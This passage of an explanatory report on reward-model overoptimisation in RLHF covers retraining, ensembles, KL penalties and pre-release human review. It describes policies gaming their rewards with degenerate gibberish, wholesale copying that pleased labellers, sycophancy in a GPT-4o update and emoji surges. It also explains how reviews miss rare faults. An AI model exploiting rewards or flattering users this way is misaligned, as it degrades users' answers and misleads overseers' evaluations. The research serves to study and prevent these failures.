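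With 60,000 labels for each of two summarisation tasks, people preferred the online policy's summaries of news articles 65 percent of the time. For Reddit posts, the paper reports both 64 and 71 percent. Online collection made no clear difference on two simpler tasks, continuing a story cheerfully or descriptively. The summarisation results are also noisy. On Reddit posts, a policy trained with 60,000 labels unexpectedly lost to one trained with 30,000 in 60 percent of comparisons.

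All these policies had a KL penalty or a KL target, so the experiment measures what retraining adds when KL is already constrained. The offline policy's main fault was that it often misreported what a post said, but it did not write gibberish.

Other runs in the same paper are better evidence about gibberish. The lack of a KL penalty led to degenerate text in a policy trained for positive sentiment, whose continuations of a story included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The reward came from a fixed classifier trained on product reviews, which the team also used as a stand-in for human labellers. Retraining on that classifier's labels would not have helped, because retraining can only bring the reward model closer to the source of its labels, and the classifier itself scores gibberish too highly.

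In the opposite case, a bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy learned to write what labellers liked least. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out after training had finished. The labellers' ratings were pushing the policy in the wrong direction, but the text remained fluent, apparently because of the KL term.

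Labellers can also teach the reward model to value the wrong thing. The online summarisation policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. It copied 71 percent of its sentences when summarising Reddit posts and 98 percent when summarising news articles, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96 and 84 percent of the time, respectively. The team suspects that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The constant flow of new labels had made quality control harder, and the team did not catch this. Retraining should therefore work against gibberish, which labellers reject, but it can reinforce a fluent exploit that they like.

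Because of these problems, Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches. Developers collect comparisons, train the reward model, freeze it while the policy trains, and then repeat. Batches are easier to check, but they give the policy longer to exploit each reward model. In Zhong's self-rating experiment, some policies degenerated into word salad within 38,400 responses, so gibberish could arise and spread within a single round.

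### What several rounds should gain

Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to predict the benefit of working in rounds. Suppose a policy travels a total distance d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, in k equal rounds. Each round covers d/k with a newly trained reward model. If every round follows the one-round curve from its own starting point, the total gain in gold reward is

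R = k · (d/k) · ( a − b log(d/k) ) = d ( a − b log d ) + b d log k

The first part of the result is the gain from a single round over the same distance, and retraining adds b·d·log k. Retraining doesn't change the coefficient a, so it doesn't help with the part of the reward model's error that resembles random noise.

With the earlier illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.3, a single round peaks at d = 10.3 with a gain of 3.1 points. Four rounds over the same distance add 0.3 × 10.3 × log 4, or about 4.3 points, for a total of 7.4. The second round adds 2.1 of those extra points, the third 1.3 and the fourth 0.9.

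The formula also implies that retraining lets the policy move further from its starting point before gold reward peaks. The distance at the peak is proportional to k, and the KL divergence is proportional to k². In the example, the KL divergence at the peak rises from 106 nats with one round to about 1,700 nats with four.

These predictions depend on two assumptions. The coefficients a and b must stay the same from round to round, although each new reward model is trained on different data and scores a different policy. Distances must also add up, which requires every round to move the policy in the same direction. If the directions were unrelated, four rounds of distance 2.6 would move it only 5.2 from its start. Gao and colleagues also expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short, because otherwise a developer could gain any amount of gold reward over a fixed distance by retraining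 often enough. They did not run the experiment.

### Four rounds with a small policy

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested retraining the reward model on fresh samples in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on AlpacaFarm instructions. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model replaced human labellers, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new proxy on those comparisons, starting from the same base model each time, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

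After the first round, gold reward fell sharply and became negative once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the policies that restarted from the original supervised model each round had positive gold reward at those distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

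Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of using the growing stock of comparisons:

- training only on the latest 1,000
- drawing a mixture from all rounds that kept the total constant
- pooling everything

Pooling gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Part of its advantage probably comes from having more data, since the pooled set was four times as large by the final round. The first reward model was very short of data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

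The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the two methods that kept it constant also prevented the collapse. When the reward model was trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, the main change from the first round was the policy that wrote the responses, which is good evidence that fresh samples themselves help. Adding a round of 4,000 comparisons from the original policy would show how much of the remaining benefit is due to quantity.

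Wolf and colleagues set β to 0.0001. At that value, a policy 200 nats from its reference model loses 0.02 points of reward, so the KL penalty can have had almost no effect. Retraining the reward model can evidently prevent a collapse in gold reward even when the penalty is very weak.

The policy's starting point in each round mattered a great deal, though. The most reliable method was to discard the trained policy, return to the supervised model and train again with the new reward model. This limits drift differently from a penalty, by giving the policy only one round of training in which to drift. Restarting doesn't explain the improvement between rounds, because the first-round policy also started from the supervised model and trained for the same number of steps. At the same KL divergence, the fourth-round policies did better because they had a better reward model.

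Continuing from the latest policy worked badly. Once that policy had overoptimised, its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with a new reward model. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses had become less varied. When a policy nearly always writes the same thing, reinforcement learning has few alternatives to reward, and labellers have few informative comparisons to make, as in the example where 99 percent of responses are gibberish. Starting partway back towards the earlier policy worked better on average but failed for the runs that had overoptimised most. Retraining is therefore much better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one.

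The results agree with Gao and colleagues' prediction that later rounds add less, but they do not test the formula cleanly. The formula assumes that each round continues from the last, and the version that did this performed worst. Its rounds were also far too long, since the first went past the peak. When each round starts fresh, the distances do not accumulate across rounds. If a and b had stayed constant, the fourth round would have repeated the first, so the improvement means that at least one of them changed.

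Average scores also make the final reward models look better than they were. Wolf and colleagues put proxy and gold rewards on the same scale and compared their full distributions. In every round the two distributions grew apart again at high KL divergence, fastest in the first round. Retraining moves the region where the reward model is accurate, but a policy trained for long enough can still leave it.

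The experiment is weaker evidence about gibberish, because it measured gold reward, and any blind spots in the gold model would carry over to every proxy trained on its labels. The policy was also tiny by current standards. But a real labeller would probably reject gibberish more reliably than this gold model, so the experiment may understate how much retraining can help.

### Old comparisons and limited reward models

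Some of the benefit of retraining is available without new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain on the original comparisons but give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. With π₁ for the policy that wrote the responses and π for the current one, the weight of a comparison between responses A and B is

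w = ( π(A) / π₁(A) ) · ( π(B) / π₁(B) )

The argument for reweighting is that a reward model too simple to match human judgement everywhere has to be less accurate on some text. Ordinary training puts the errors in text that the first policy rarely wrote, and even unlimited data from that policy leaves them there. Reweighting moves the errors away from the text that the current policy writes. In tests on summarisation and chatbot instructions, reweighting produced better final policies than standard RLHF.

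Reweighting should do very little about gibberish. If the original policy never wrote a string of stray symbols, the dataset has no comparisons that include it, so there is nothing to weight more heavily. The weights also become unmanageable as the policy moves away from the original. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, the log weight of a pair written by the current policy averages 20, so a typical weight is about 500 million and a few old comparisons can outweigh the rest. The method's success suggests that some of retraining's benefit on ordinary text comes from focusing the reward model on the kind of responses the current policy writes, but correcting its scores for gibberish requires new comparisons.

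Fresh samples can also cause harm. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that a policy which chooses the reward model's training data can reinforce the errors it exploits. They treat the process as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by fitting the policy's output. A policy that took this response into account would train on an effective reward of

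r(x, y) + ⟨ g, I(x, y) ⟩

Here I(x, y) is the change in the reward model's parameters if response y gets slightly more weight in its training data, and g is the direction of change that would most increase the policy's average reward. The second term measures how much retraining on a response would raise or lower the policy's future scores. This term tends to be negative for an overrated response, because labellers will mark it down. A far-sighted policy would avoid such text even while it still scored well.

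Ordinary RLHF leaves this term out and trains only on the current score. The policy then exploits the current reward model, and the next one is trained on the resulting narrow set of bad responses. In small-scale tests, collapse was especially likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true goal. Adding an approximation of the missing term prevented collapse in those tests and with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

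The proofs assume that the reward model always has a single best fit, which large neural networks do not. The argument also seems weaker for gibberish than for subtle faults. A modern reward model already gives most random nonsense a low score, so it has the capacity to tell broken text from readable text and mainly lacks examples of the nonsense it scores too highly. Consistent with this, even Wolf and colleagues' 70-million-parameter reward models improved with retraining, and pooling the comparisons kept earlier, more varied responses in the data.

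### Looking for failures in advance

Developers can look for responses that a reward model overrates before the policy they are training produces them. In the Nvidia paper *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate policy to search for such responses. They added about 1,000 of these to the comparison data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they repeated the search on the new model. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

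The search found serious errors in well-regarded reward models. One with 70 billion parameters gave high scores to long responses with nonsense in the middle. Ordinary retraining might miss this kind of error for a long time, because few policies would write such a response by chance.

Bukharin and colleagues also measured how often ordinary training produces such failures. They trained a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, then counted responses that the proxy rated above average but the gold reward model placed near the bottom of the usual range. The over-trained policy produced them for 1.3 percent of test prompts, while the dedicated search found them for every prompt. Most of the over-trained policy's responses were still good, with small faults such as too much formatting. In this experiment at least, over-training rarely led the policy to exploit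 the reward model's many errors.

Retraining on the failures still helped in practice. With real preference data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test of accuracy, rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so a developer relying on that test would have seen almost no sign that the new model was more robust.

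The full procedure required 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary RLHF, but no extra human labelling. Policies did worse when the researchers added many more than 1,000 examples, perhaps because the failures were too alike and the reward model overfitted to them. The search also depends on a second reward model to identify bad responses. If both models overrate the same gibberish, the search will miss it, and the error will remain until a policy produces that text and a person reads it.

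## How much do reward-model ensembles help?

In an ensemble, the other reward models' low scores can offset one model's mistakenly high score during training, before any gibberish appears. In experiments, ensembles reduce overoptimisation but do not remove errors that all the models share. They probably work better against gibberish than against fluent exploits, although there is little direct evidence.

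### Combining the scores

Reward models trained on the same comparisons usually give similar scores to familiar text. Their scores for strange text depend more on accidents of training, such as the order of the examples, so those scores should disagree more often. Disagreement is a sign that the scores are unreliable.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining scores:

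- the mean
- the minimum, also called the worst case
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response

Suppose four models give some gibberish 1 point, a fifth gives it 11, and all five give a good answer 4. A policy trained on the fifth model alone would earn 7 more points for the gibberish than for the good answer. Across the ensemble, the gibberish has a mean of 3, a minimum of 1 and, with a λ of 0.5, a variance-penalised score of 3 − 0.5 × 16 = −5. The good answer scores 4 by all three rules, so it always ranks higher, but by only 1 point under the mean. If the fifth model had given the gibberish 17 points, the gibberish would have had a mean of 4.2 and ranked above the good answer under that rule.

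These rules need scores on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry loss leaves the zero point arbitrary, so it can differ between models and from prompt to prompt, and taking the minimum may just select the model with the lowest zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fix this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

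Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula for the combined reward:

−β log( average of exp( −r/β ) )

where the average runs over the models' scores r. The result approaches the mean when β is very large and the minimum when β is close to zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Hahami and colleagues use the same β as in the KL penalty, so a developer who weakens the penalty also becomes more cautious about disagreement. They describe this as a simplification, and the two coefficients could differ.

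With a β of 1, the formula gives the example's gibberish a score of 1.2. The variance rule's score of −5 is lower than all five models' scores because one extreme score inflates the variance. A small ensemble also estimates the variance poorly, with a typical relative error of 71 percent for five models.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose five reward models each have a 10 percent chance of overrating a given string, independently of one another. All five will overrate it only once in 100,000 cases, so gibberish rarely scores well if the ensemble uses the lowest of the five scores. But if half of each model's errors are common to all of them, all five will overrate at least 5 percent of strings, which is 5,000 times the rate for independent errors. Adding more models that share those errors won't bring the rate below 5 percent.

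Taking the mean score lets through more overrated strings than taking the minimum. If overrating by three of the five models is enough to get a string past the mean, 0.9 percent of strings get through when errors are independent, compared with 0.001 percent for the minimum. With the shared errors, the figures are 5.1 and 5.0 percent, so the choice of rule matters much less when the models make the same mistakes.

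Even a very low error rate doesn't guarantee safety, because training favours whatever scores highly. If all five models score one string in 100,000 too highly, there will be 10,000 such strings in a billion. An ensemble can still make these strings harder for training to reach. If the policy moves towards gibberish through a series of intermediate texts, each one has to raise the combined score.

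Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse errors that vary in size. If J evaluators have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ² ( 1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J )

Adding evaluators reduces the variance of their average error towards ρσ² but not below it, where σ² is each evaluator's error variance and ρ is the correlation between any two evaluators' errors. A panel of J evaluators is equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four evaluators were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. By this formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only 1.8.

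They also prove that disagreement among evaluators can't reveal an error they all share. If a response were one point worse and every evaluator overrated it by one more point, the scores would be the same. Detecting the error takes outside information, such as a human judgement or a checkable answer.

In another test, evaluators chose among 32 answers that a small language model gave to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Five evaluators together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single evaluators, and their scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. Using the minimum score or penalizing disagreement did not clearly beat using the mean score, as one would expect if the evaluators shared most of their errors. However, the small model solved only 3 percent of the problems, so the test had little power to detect differences between these methods.

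### Best-of-n and PPO

Coste and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' set-up, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Their main ensemble had five proxy reward models with 44 million parameters each. All five learned from the same data and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. In some experiments the researchers reversed 25 percent of the labels to simulate disagreement among human labellers.

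"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" first tests ensembles with best-of-n sampling, using up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Ensembles improved final gold reward over the average single reward model by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. Scoring responses by the ensemble's mean reward led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Using the lowest reward in the ensemble, or subtracting a variance penalty from the mean, showed no overoptimisation with either set of labels.

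In the harder test of reinforcement learning, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising variance reduced overoptimisation over 3,000 steps of PPO without a KL penalty, but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a β of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance, and gold reward stayed stable when the researchers extended a noisy-label experiment to 10,000 steps. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a β 20 times as large (0.2), which lowered performance significantly.

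The good result at a β of 0.01 therefore needed both the ensemble and the KL penalty, since a penalty that weak was not enough by itself. A developer who saw only the final policy could not attribute the result to just one of them.

Coste and colleagues also print sample answers, which most experiments on overoptimisation don't. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model gives the right one, then repeatedly describes it as a major hub and a popular destination. Asked for an analogy for cloud computing, it writes a string of sentences beginning "It is the cloud that is". The policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty repeat themselves much less, although one of their answers still mentions quick and easy access to data four times.

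The single-model answers come close to endless repetition, a form of degenerate output, though each sentence is grammatical. All three policies had a β of 0.01, so the difference probably came from the ensemble rather than a stronger KL penalty. This is some of the most direct evidence that ensembles reduce degenerate text, but it covers only two prompts and doesn't include how often such text occurs.

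### Models with different pretraining

Reward models that start from the same pretrained model may inherit the same errors. To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per size.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar text but often ranked different responses highest. Given 64 summaries of a Reddit post, two 3-billion-parameter models ranked the same summary highest 26 percent of the time if their pretraining differed and 43 percent of the time if it was the same.

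More diverse ensembles performed better. When the best of 64 sampled summaries was chosen by the mean score of five 3-billion-parameter reward models, it beat the supervised model's summary 90.0 percent of the time if the reward models differed in pretraining and 87.3 percent if they differed only in fine-tuning. Single reward models averaged 85.3 percent. These win rates are based on a larger reward model's scores.

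The same judge scored policies after PPO. The table gives average rewards for Reddit summaries, using the mean to combine scores.

| Reward model | 220M, β = 0.01 | 220M, β = 0.03 | 770M, β = 0.01 | 770M, β = 0.03 | 3B, β = 0.01 | 3B, β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | −1.78 | −0.46 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.73 | 1.59 |
| Five, different fine-tuning | −1.31 | −0.46 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 2.36 | 2.09 |
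| Five, different pretraining | −0.82 | −0.34 | 2.04 | 1.85 | 2.37 | 2.00 |

With the smallest reward models, tripling β helped more than either ensemble did. With the largest, both ensembles helped substantially, and the larger β lowered the reward. An ensemble of weak reward models was therefore a poor substitute for a KL penalty on this task. Pretraining the ensemble members differently gave a clear advantage at 770 million parameters but almost none at 3 billion, at least when their rewards were averaged.

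The judge may score all these policies too highly because it was trained on the same preference data as the smaller models. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimisation when they used a separate language model as the judge.

They also identified five exploits that survived even in ensembles whose members had different pretraining, all of which produced readable text. Roughly 50 percent of a chat assistant's answers came to contain lists, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers.

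### Averaging the models' weights

A five-model ensemble must score every response five times. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the reward models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, into a single model. This works because all the models start from the same pretrained model and their weights remain compatible after fine-tuning. Averaging the weights of networks trained separately from scratch would not normally produce a working model.

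In their simplified theory, if a training run learns to rely on some feature of the text with probability p, averaging many models' scores gives that feature an influence of p, while averaging the models' weights gives it p². A quirk that one run in five picks up has an influence of 0.2 under score averaging and 0.04 under weight averaging. A feature that every run learns keeps its full influence of 1 under both. Weight averaging should therefore suppress the quirks of individual runs more strongly than an ordinary ensemble does, but it leaves shared errors intact.

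Ramé and colleagues found that, on Reddit summaries, a policy trained with an averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4 percent of the time, according to a language model judge. Averaging more models delayed the eventual collapse in quality but did not prevent it, and going from six models to ten did not improve the best result. The best KL penalty weight, β, was lower than for a single reward model because the policy could move further before quality fell. They compared averaging with ordinary ensembles of only two models, so it might not beat an ensemble of five.

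Weight averaging also has a built-in limitation. It requires shared pretraining, so it can't use the extra diversity that helped Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles.

More recent work has mostly reduced the compute that ensembles need. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) train one reward model whose expanded layers each contain one general part and seven specialised ones, then merge the parts into an ordinary network. In PPO with a β of 0.01, the better versions of this model generally achieved higher gold reward than four-model ensembles or a weight average of three models. Gold reward still declined after its peak, and the parts are all trained on the same preference data, so they can share its biases.

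### Gibberish compared with fluent exploits

In *Helping or Herding?*, policies trained with reward-model ensembles exploited the reward in readable text, but policies trained on single reward models had the same readable faults. Every PPO run also had a KL penalty, so there may have been no gibberish for the ensembles to prevent.

A better reason to expect protection is that a reward model usually scores gibberish very low unless the string fools it. Suppose one model in an ensemble of five scores a string 26 points above a good answer, like the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found, while the other four score it 21 points below, like random gibberish. The string's mean score is then about 12 points below the good answer's. If it fooled two models, its mean would still be about 2 points below, so it has to fool at least three to outscore the good answer.

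An ensemble is much less effective against a fluent exploit. If one model scores a padded answer 3 points above a concise one and the other four score it half a point below, the padded answer still wins by 0.2 points on average. The other models may well favour the padded answer too, because a preference for length or lists can come from the comparisons that all the models are trained on.

The main objection is that reward models may not disagree about gibberish. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data, where every model can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This may apply especially to gibberish, which is further from the training data than a bulleted list. Bukharin and colleagues' results can't settle the matter because they searched only for text that reward models scored differently.

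Ensembles are therefore probably better at stopping gibberish than at stopping fluent exploits, if their members' errors on gibberish are mostly independent. Zhang and colleagues' attack could test this. It needs only a final score, so it could train against the minimum of five reward models as easily as against one. If it still found high-scoring gibberish, an ensemble would offer much less protection than the calculation above suggests.

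## What does human evaluation filter out before release?

Human evaluation can stop a developer from releasing a model that writes gibberish, but unlike an ensemble, it does nothing to stop training from producing one.

### From checkpoint to release

Developers usually have several training runs to choose from, each with checkpoints saved at intervals. Lambert recommends trying about ten learning rates on a new base model, then repeating the best few settings with different random seeds and keeping the strongest result. Developers may discard the worst runs on automatic measurements alone, before anyone reads their output. A very large KL divergence can indicate a bug or a broken model, and so can a drop of 10 to 20 points on knowledge tests, because post-training normally hardly changes those scores.

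*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the later steps at Meta, which trained 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before the public launch, annotators chatted with the new and old versions at once and picked the better reply at each turn. The conversation then continued from one of the two replies, chosen at random, so that neither version determined its direction. Programs and judge models also measured features such as length, emoji use, refusals and long blocks of unformatted text. After the launch, each new version went through a seven-day A/B test, which typically sent 10 percent of live traffic to the new version and 10 percent to the current one.

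Evaluation results often conflict, so someone has to choose which checkpoint to release. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil language model whose developers set a selection rule in advance, but no checkpoint satisfied it. The team waived one failed test item, a manual preview of the leading candidate gave mixed results, and the first author chose the release checkpoint. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that compresses text for coding agents. Its developers released an earlier checkpoint instead of the final one because only the earlier one passed all four tests on real workloads. They admit that the choice is "not fully determined by the numbers we can publish". Both teams relied on judgement that an outsider could not reconstruct from the scores, and neither was filtering out gibberish.

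A developer who dislikes every checkpoint can change the settings and train again, which affects what the policy learns. Suppose reviewers find gibberish in one response in 20 and the developer raises β. In the earlier example of a 20-token string, raising β from 0.04 to 0.06 made gibberish that the policy had favoured vanishingly rare. The new run could therefore produce gibberish at a rate far below anything the reviewers could measure. The KL penalty would be keeping the rate low, but the developer would have set its strength in response to what reviewers found in the samples.

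### How much gibberish a review can catch

If a checkpoint writes gibberish in a fraction p of its responses, reviewers who read n independent responses see at least one example with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives this probability for reviews of three sizes.

| Rate of gibberish | 300 responses | 10,000 responses | 1 million responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
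| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 10% | over 99.9% |

Human review can therefore explain why released models don't produce gibberish often, but not why they don't produce it rarely. A checkpoint that produces gibberish in 1 of every 1,000 responses would pass a 300-response review about three times in four. A user who read 50 of its responses a day would see gibberish about every three weeks. At 1 in 100,000, the same user would wait more than five years on average, so most users can also miss a fault that reviewers missed. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a fault that rare, reviewers would need to read about 300,000 responses, which would take 2,500 hours at 30 seconds each.

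The number of different prompts matters too. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 always triggers gibberish and the others never do. Reviewers who read one response to each of 300 prompts have a 26 percent chance of catching the fault. If they read ten responses to each of 30 prompts instead, the total is the same but the chance is only 3 percent.

The win rate from side-by-side ratings is a poor way to find gibberish, because occasional gibberish barely lowers it. If 1 percent of a checkpoint's responses were gibberish and the rest were unchanged, it would win 49.5 percent of comparisons with its predecessor, and distinguishing that from 50 percent would take roughly 40,000 comparisons. If raters can also report broken responses, a single one is enough to reveal the problem. Meta's annotators ranked responses and also answered questions about individual ones, including whether a response repeated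 a stock pattern.

Live tests cover far more text, but nobody reads most of it. If 1 in 100,000 responses were broken, a test with a million responses would contain about ten of them, too few to affect average engagement or the share of thumbs-down ratings.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the same problem for dangerous behaviour. Test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of prompts, but deployed models answer billions a day. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce 10,000 failures in a billion daily replies. Their method estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the behaviour, even if no sampled response contains it, and extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten 86 percent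 of the time. Gibberish would be harder to forecast because the version of the method that needs the least compute calculates the probability of one specified output, and gibberish can take countless forms.

### Automatic checks

Programs can check millions of responses for the most common kinds of broken text. One simple test for loops measures the share of a response's ten-word sequences that appeared earlier in it. That share is close to zero in an ordinary answer, but 98 percent in a 1,000-word response that consists of one 20-word sentence repeated 50 times. Another test counts characters from writing systems that an answer to the prompt wouldn't need. A third flags responses that reach the length limit, as loops usually do.

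These tests sometimes flag normal responses, but few enough that people can review everything flagged. Suppose a test catches all the gibberish and wrongly flags one normal response in 1,000. If one response in 100,000 is gibberish, the test flags about 1,010 in a million, of which ten are gibberish. A reviewer could read all 1,010 in a day or so.

Developers have used such measurements to find broken text and reduce it through further training. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that, after supervised fine-tuning, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed to finish 21.1 percent of its responses in languages other than English because it either looped or ran out of tokens. Two versions of reinforcement learning, one of which rewarded only correct answers, cut that rate to 0.3 and 0.5 percent.

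A learned reward model can do the same job. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) describes a supervised checkpoint that repeated itself. The developers trained it against a reward model built from human preferences, which gave low scores to repetitive and hard-to-read answers. On a coding benchmark, the share of answers cut off for length fell from 5.27 to 0.38 percent. In both projects, measuring the broken text gave the developers a reason not to release the supervised checkpoint.

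Some loops still get through. Nie and colleagues report an "Infinity Loop" fault, in which their model repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Meta used response length to find the prompts that caused this, changed its preference training and added a penalty for long responses during reinforcement learning. The loop rate in live traffic fell by 57.8 percent, so users must have been getting loops before the fix, and some presumably still got them afterwards. Other released models loop too. An automatic check in *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) flagged about 12 to 14 percent of Mistral's responses on health misinformation.

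Automatic checks are better than people at finding rare cases of a known kind of broken text, but they miss kinds their designers didn't think of, which people recognise more easily. For example, the summary of the gymnastics post from Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimised policy would pass all three tests above because it is short, mostly in English words and free of loops. A person would reject it at once, and would soon notice the template it shares with the policy's other summaries.

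### Faults that reviewers like

OpenAI had to roll back its April 2025 update to GPT-4o even though the update had gone through the same kinds of review. According to OpenAI, the offline tests, including behavioural ones, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and OpenAI had no pre-release test that tracked it.

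The company chose to rely on the good numbers over the testers' impressions. The update began reaching users on Thursday, April 24, and the rollout finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

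The live test was a weak safeguard here because it relied on users' immediate reactions, as did the new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those reactions favour flattery if people enjoy it, so the test shared much of the training's bias. Human reviewers help only where their errors differ from the reward model's, and on gibberish the errors should differ almost completely. A model that wrote symbols in one reply out of 20 would have collected thumbs-down ratings, and testers would have judged it worse than "slightly off".

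Meta had a similar failure with a clearer link to the reward model. On conversations from users, the reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 percent for successful versions. On internal conversations, the figure was 43.7 percent. Engagement depth fell by 2.9 percent in the live test. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had overfitted to the reward model, with a surge in emoji as one visible symptom. The overoptimised version had passed offline review, but its replies were still readable. Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

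Even a fault that staff notice may not block a release if it is mild enough. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins survived several releases because a single mention in an answer seemed harmless. OpenAI contrasts the habit with bugs that show up as a collapsing test score or a spike in a training metric. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. Employees noticed the habit immediately when they began testing GPT-5.5 in the coding tool Codex. OpenAI kept the model and added an instruction to suppress the mentions, a fix that would work poorly on a model that wrote gibberish.

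The GPT-4o episode is therefore weak evidence that gibberish could pass the same review. It does show that a company can overrule its testers. OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the live test looks good.

### The runs that outsiders never see

If human evaluation were the main safeguard, developers should have records of many checkpoints rejected for broken text. No developer of a widely used chat model seems to have published such a case in 2025 or 2026. Meta's loops come closest, but Meta fixed them after the product was public.

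Smaller projects provide partial examples of the kind of run a developer abandons. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026) describes a pilot for a document-transcription model in which reinforcement learning updated all of the language model's weights. The model quickly drifted away from the supervised checkpoint, and training became unstable. The example is only partial because instability need not mean gibberish, and the project was not training a chat model on human preferences.

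The lack of published cases of degenerate text is poor evidence that they don't happen. In *What Broke & Why*, a book organised around failed training runs, Verma (2026) writes that the field mostly publishes the small fraction of runs that worked. In one of the book's failed runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The book's runs used checkable rewards and only a few processors, so they are weak evidence of how often training against a reward model makes a large chat model produce gibberish. But companies have even less reason than an independent author to describe their failures, and they do many more runs that could fail. Lambert estimates that developing a post-training recipe can take 10 to 100 times the computing power of the final few runs.

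Released models are weak evidence of how often training goes wrong, because a good filter makes very different failure rates look alike. Suppose reviewers catch 95 percent of degenerate checkpoints and the developer releases one of those that pass. If 40 percent of checkpoints are degenerate, about 3.2 percent of releases will be too. If only 5 percent are, about 0.3 percent of releases will be. The chance of twenty clean releases in a row is 52 percent in the first case and 95 percent in the second, so an outsider who saw all twenty would have less than two-to-one evidence for the lower failure rate.

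## What do production pipelines show about which safeguard does the work?

Several developers have trained large models without a KL penalty on tasks with checkable answers, and the results were readable enough to release. None of the pipelines described below clearly did this with a preference reward model. DeepSeek kept a very small penalty, still saw its policy exploit a reward model, and limited training with that kind of reward to 400 steps. These differences are useful evidence, but they can't show how much each safeguard contributes because every pipeline has several.

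### Four recipes

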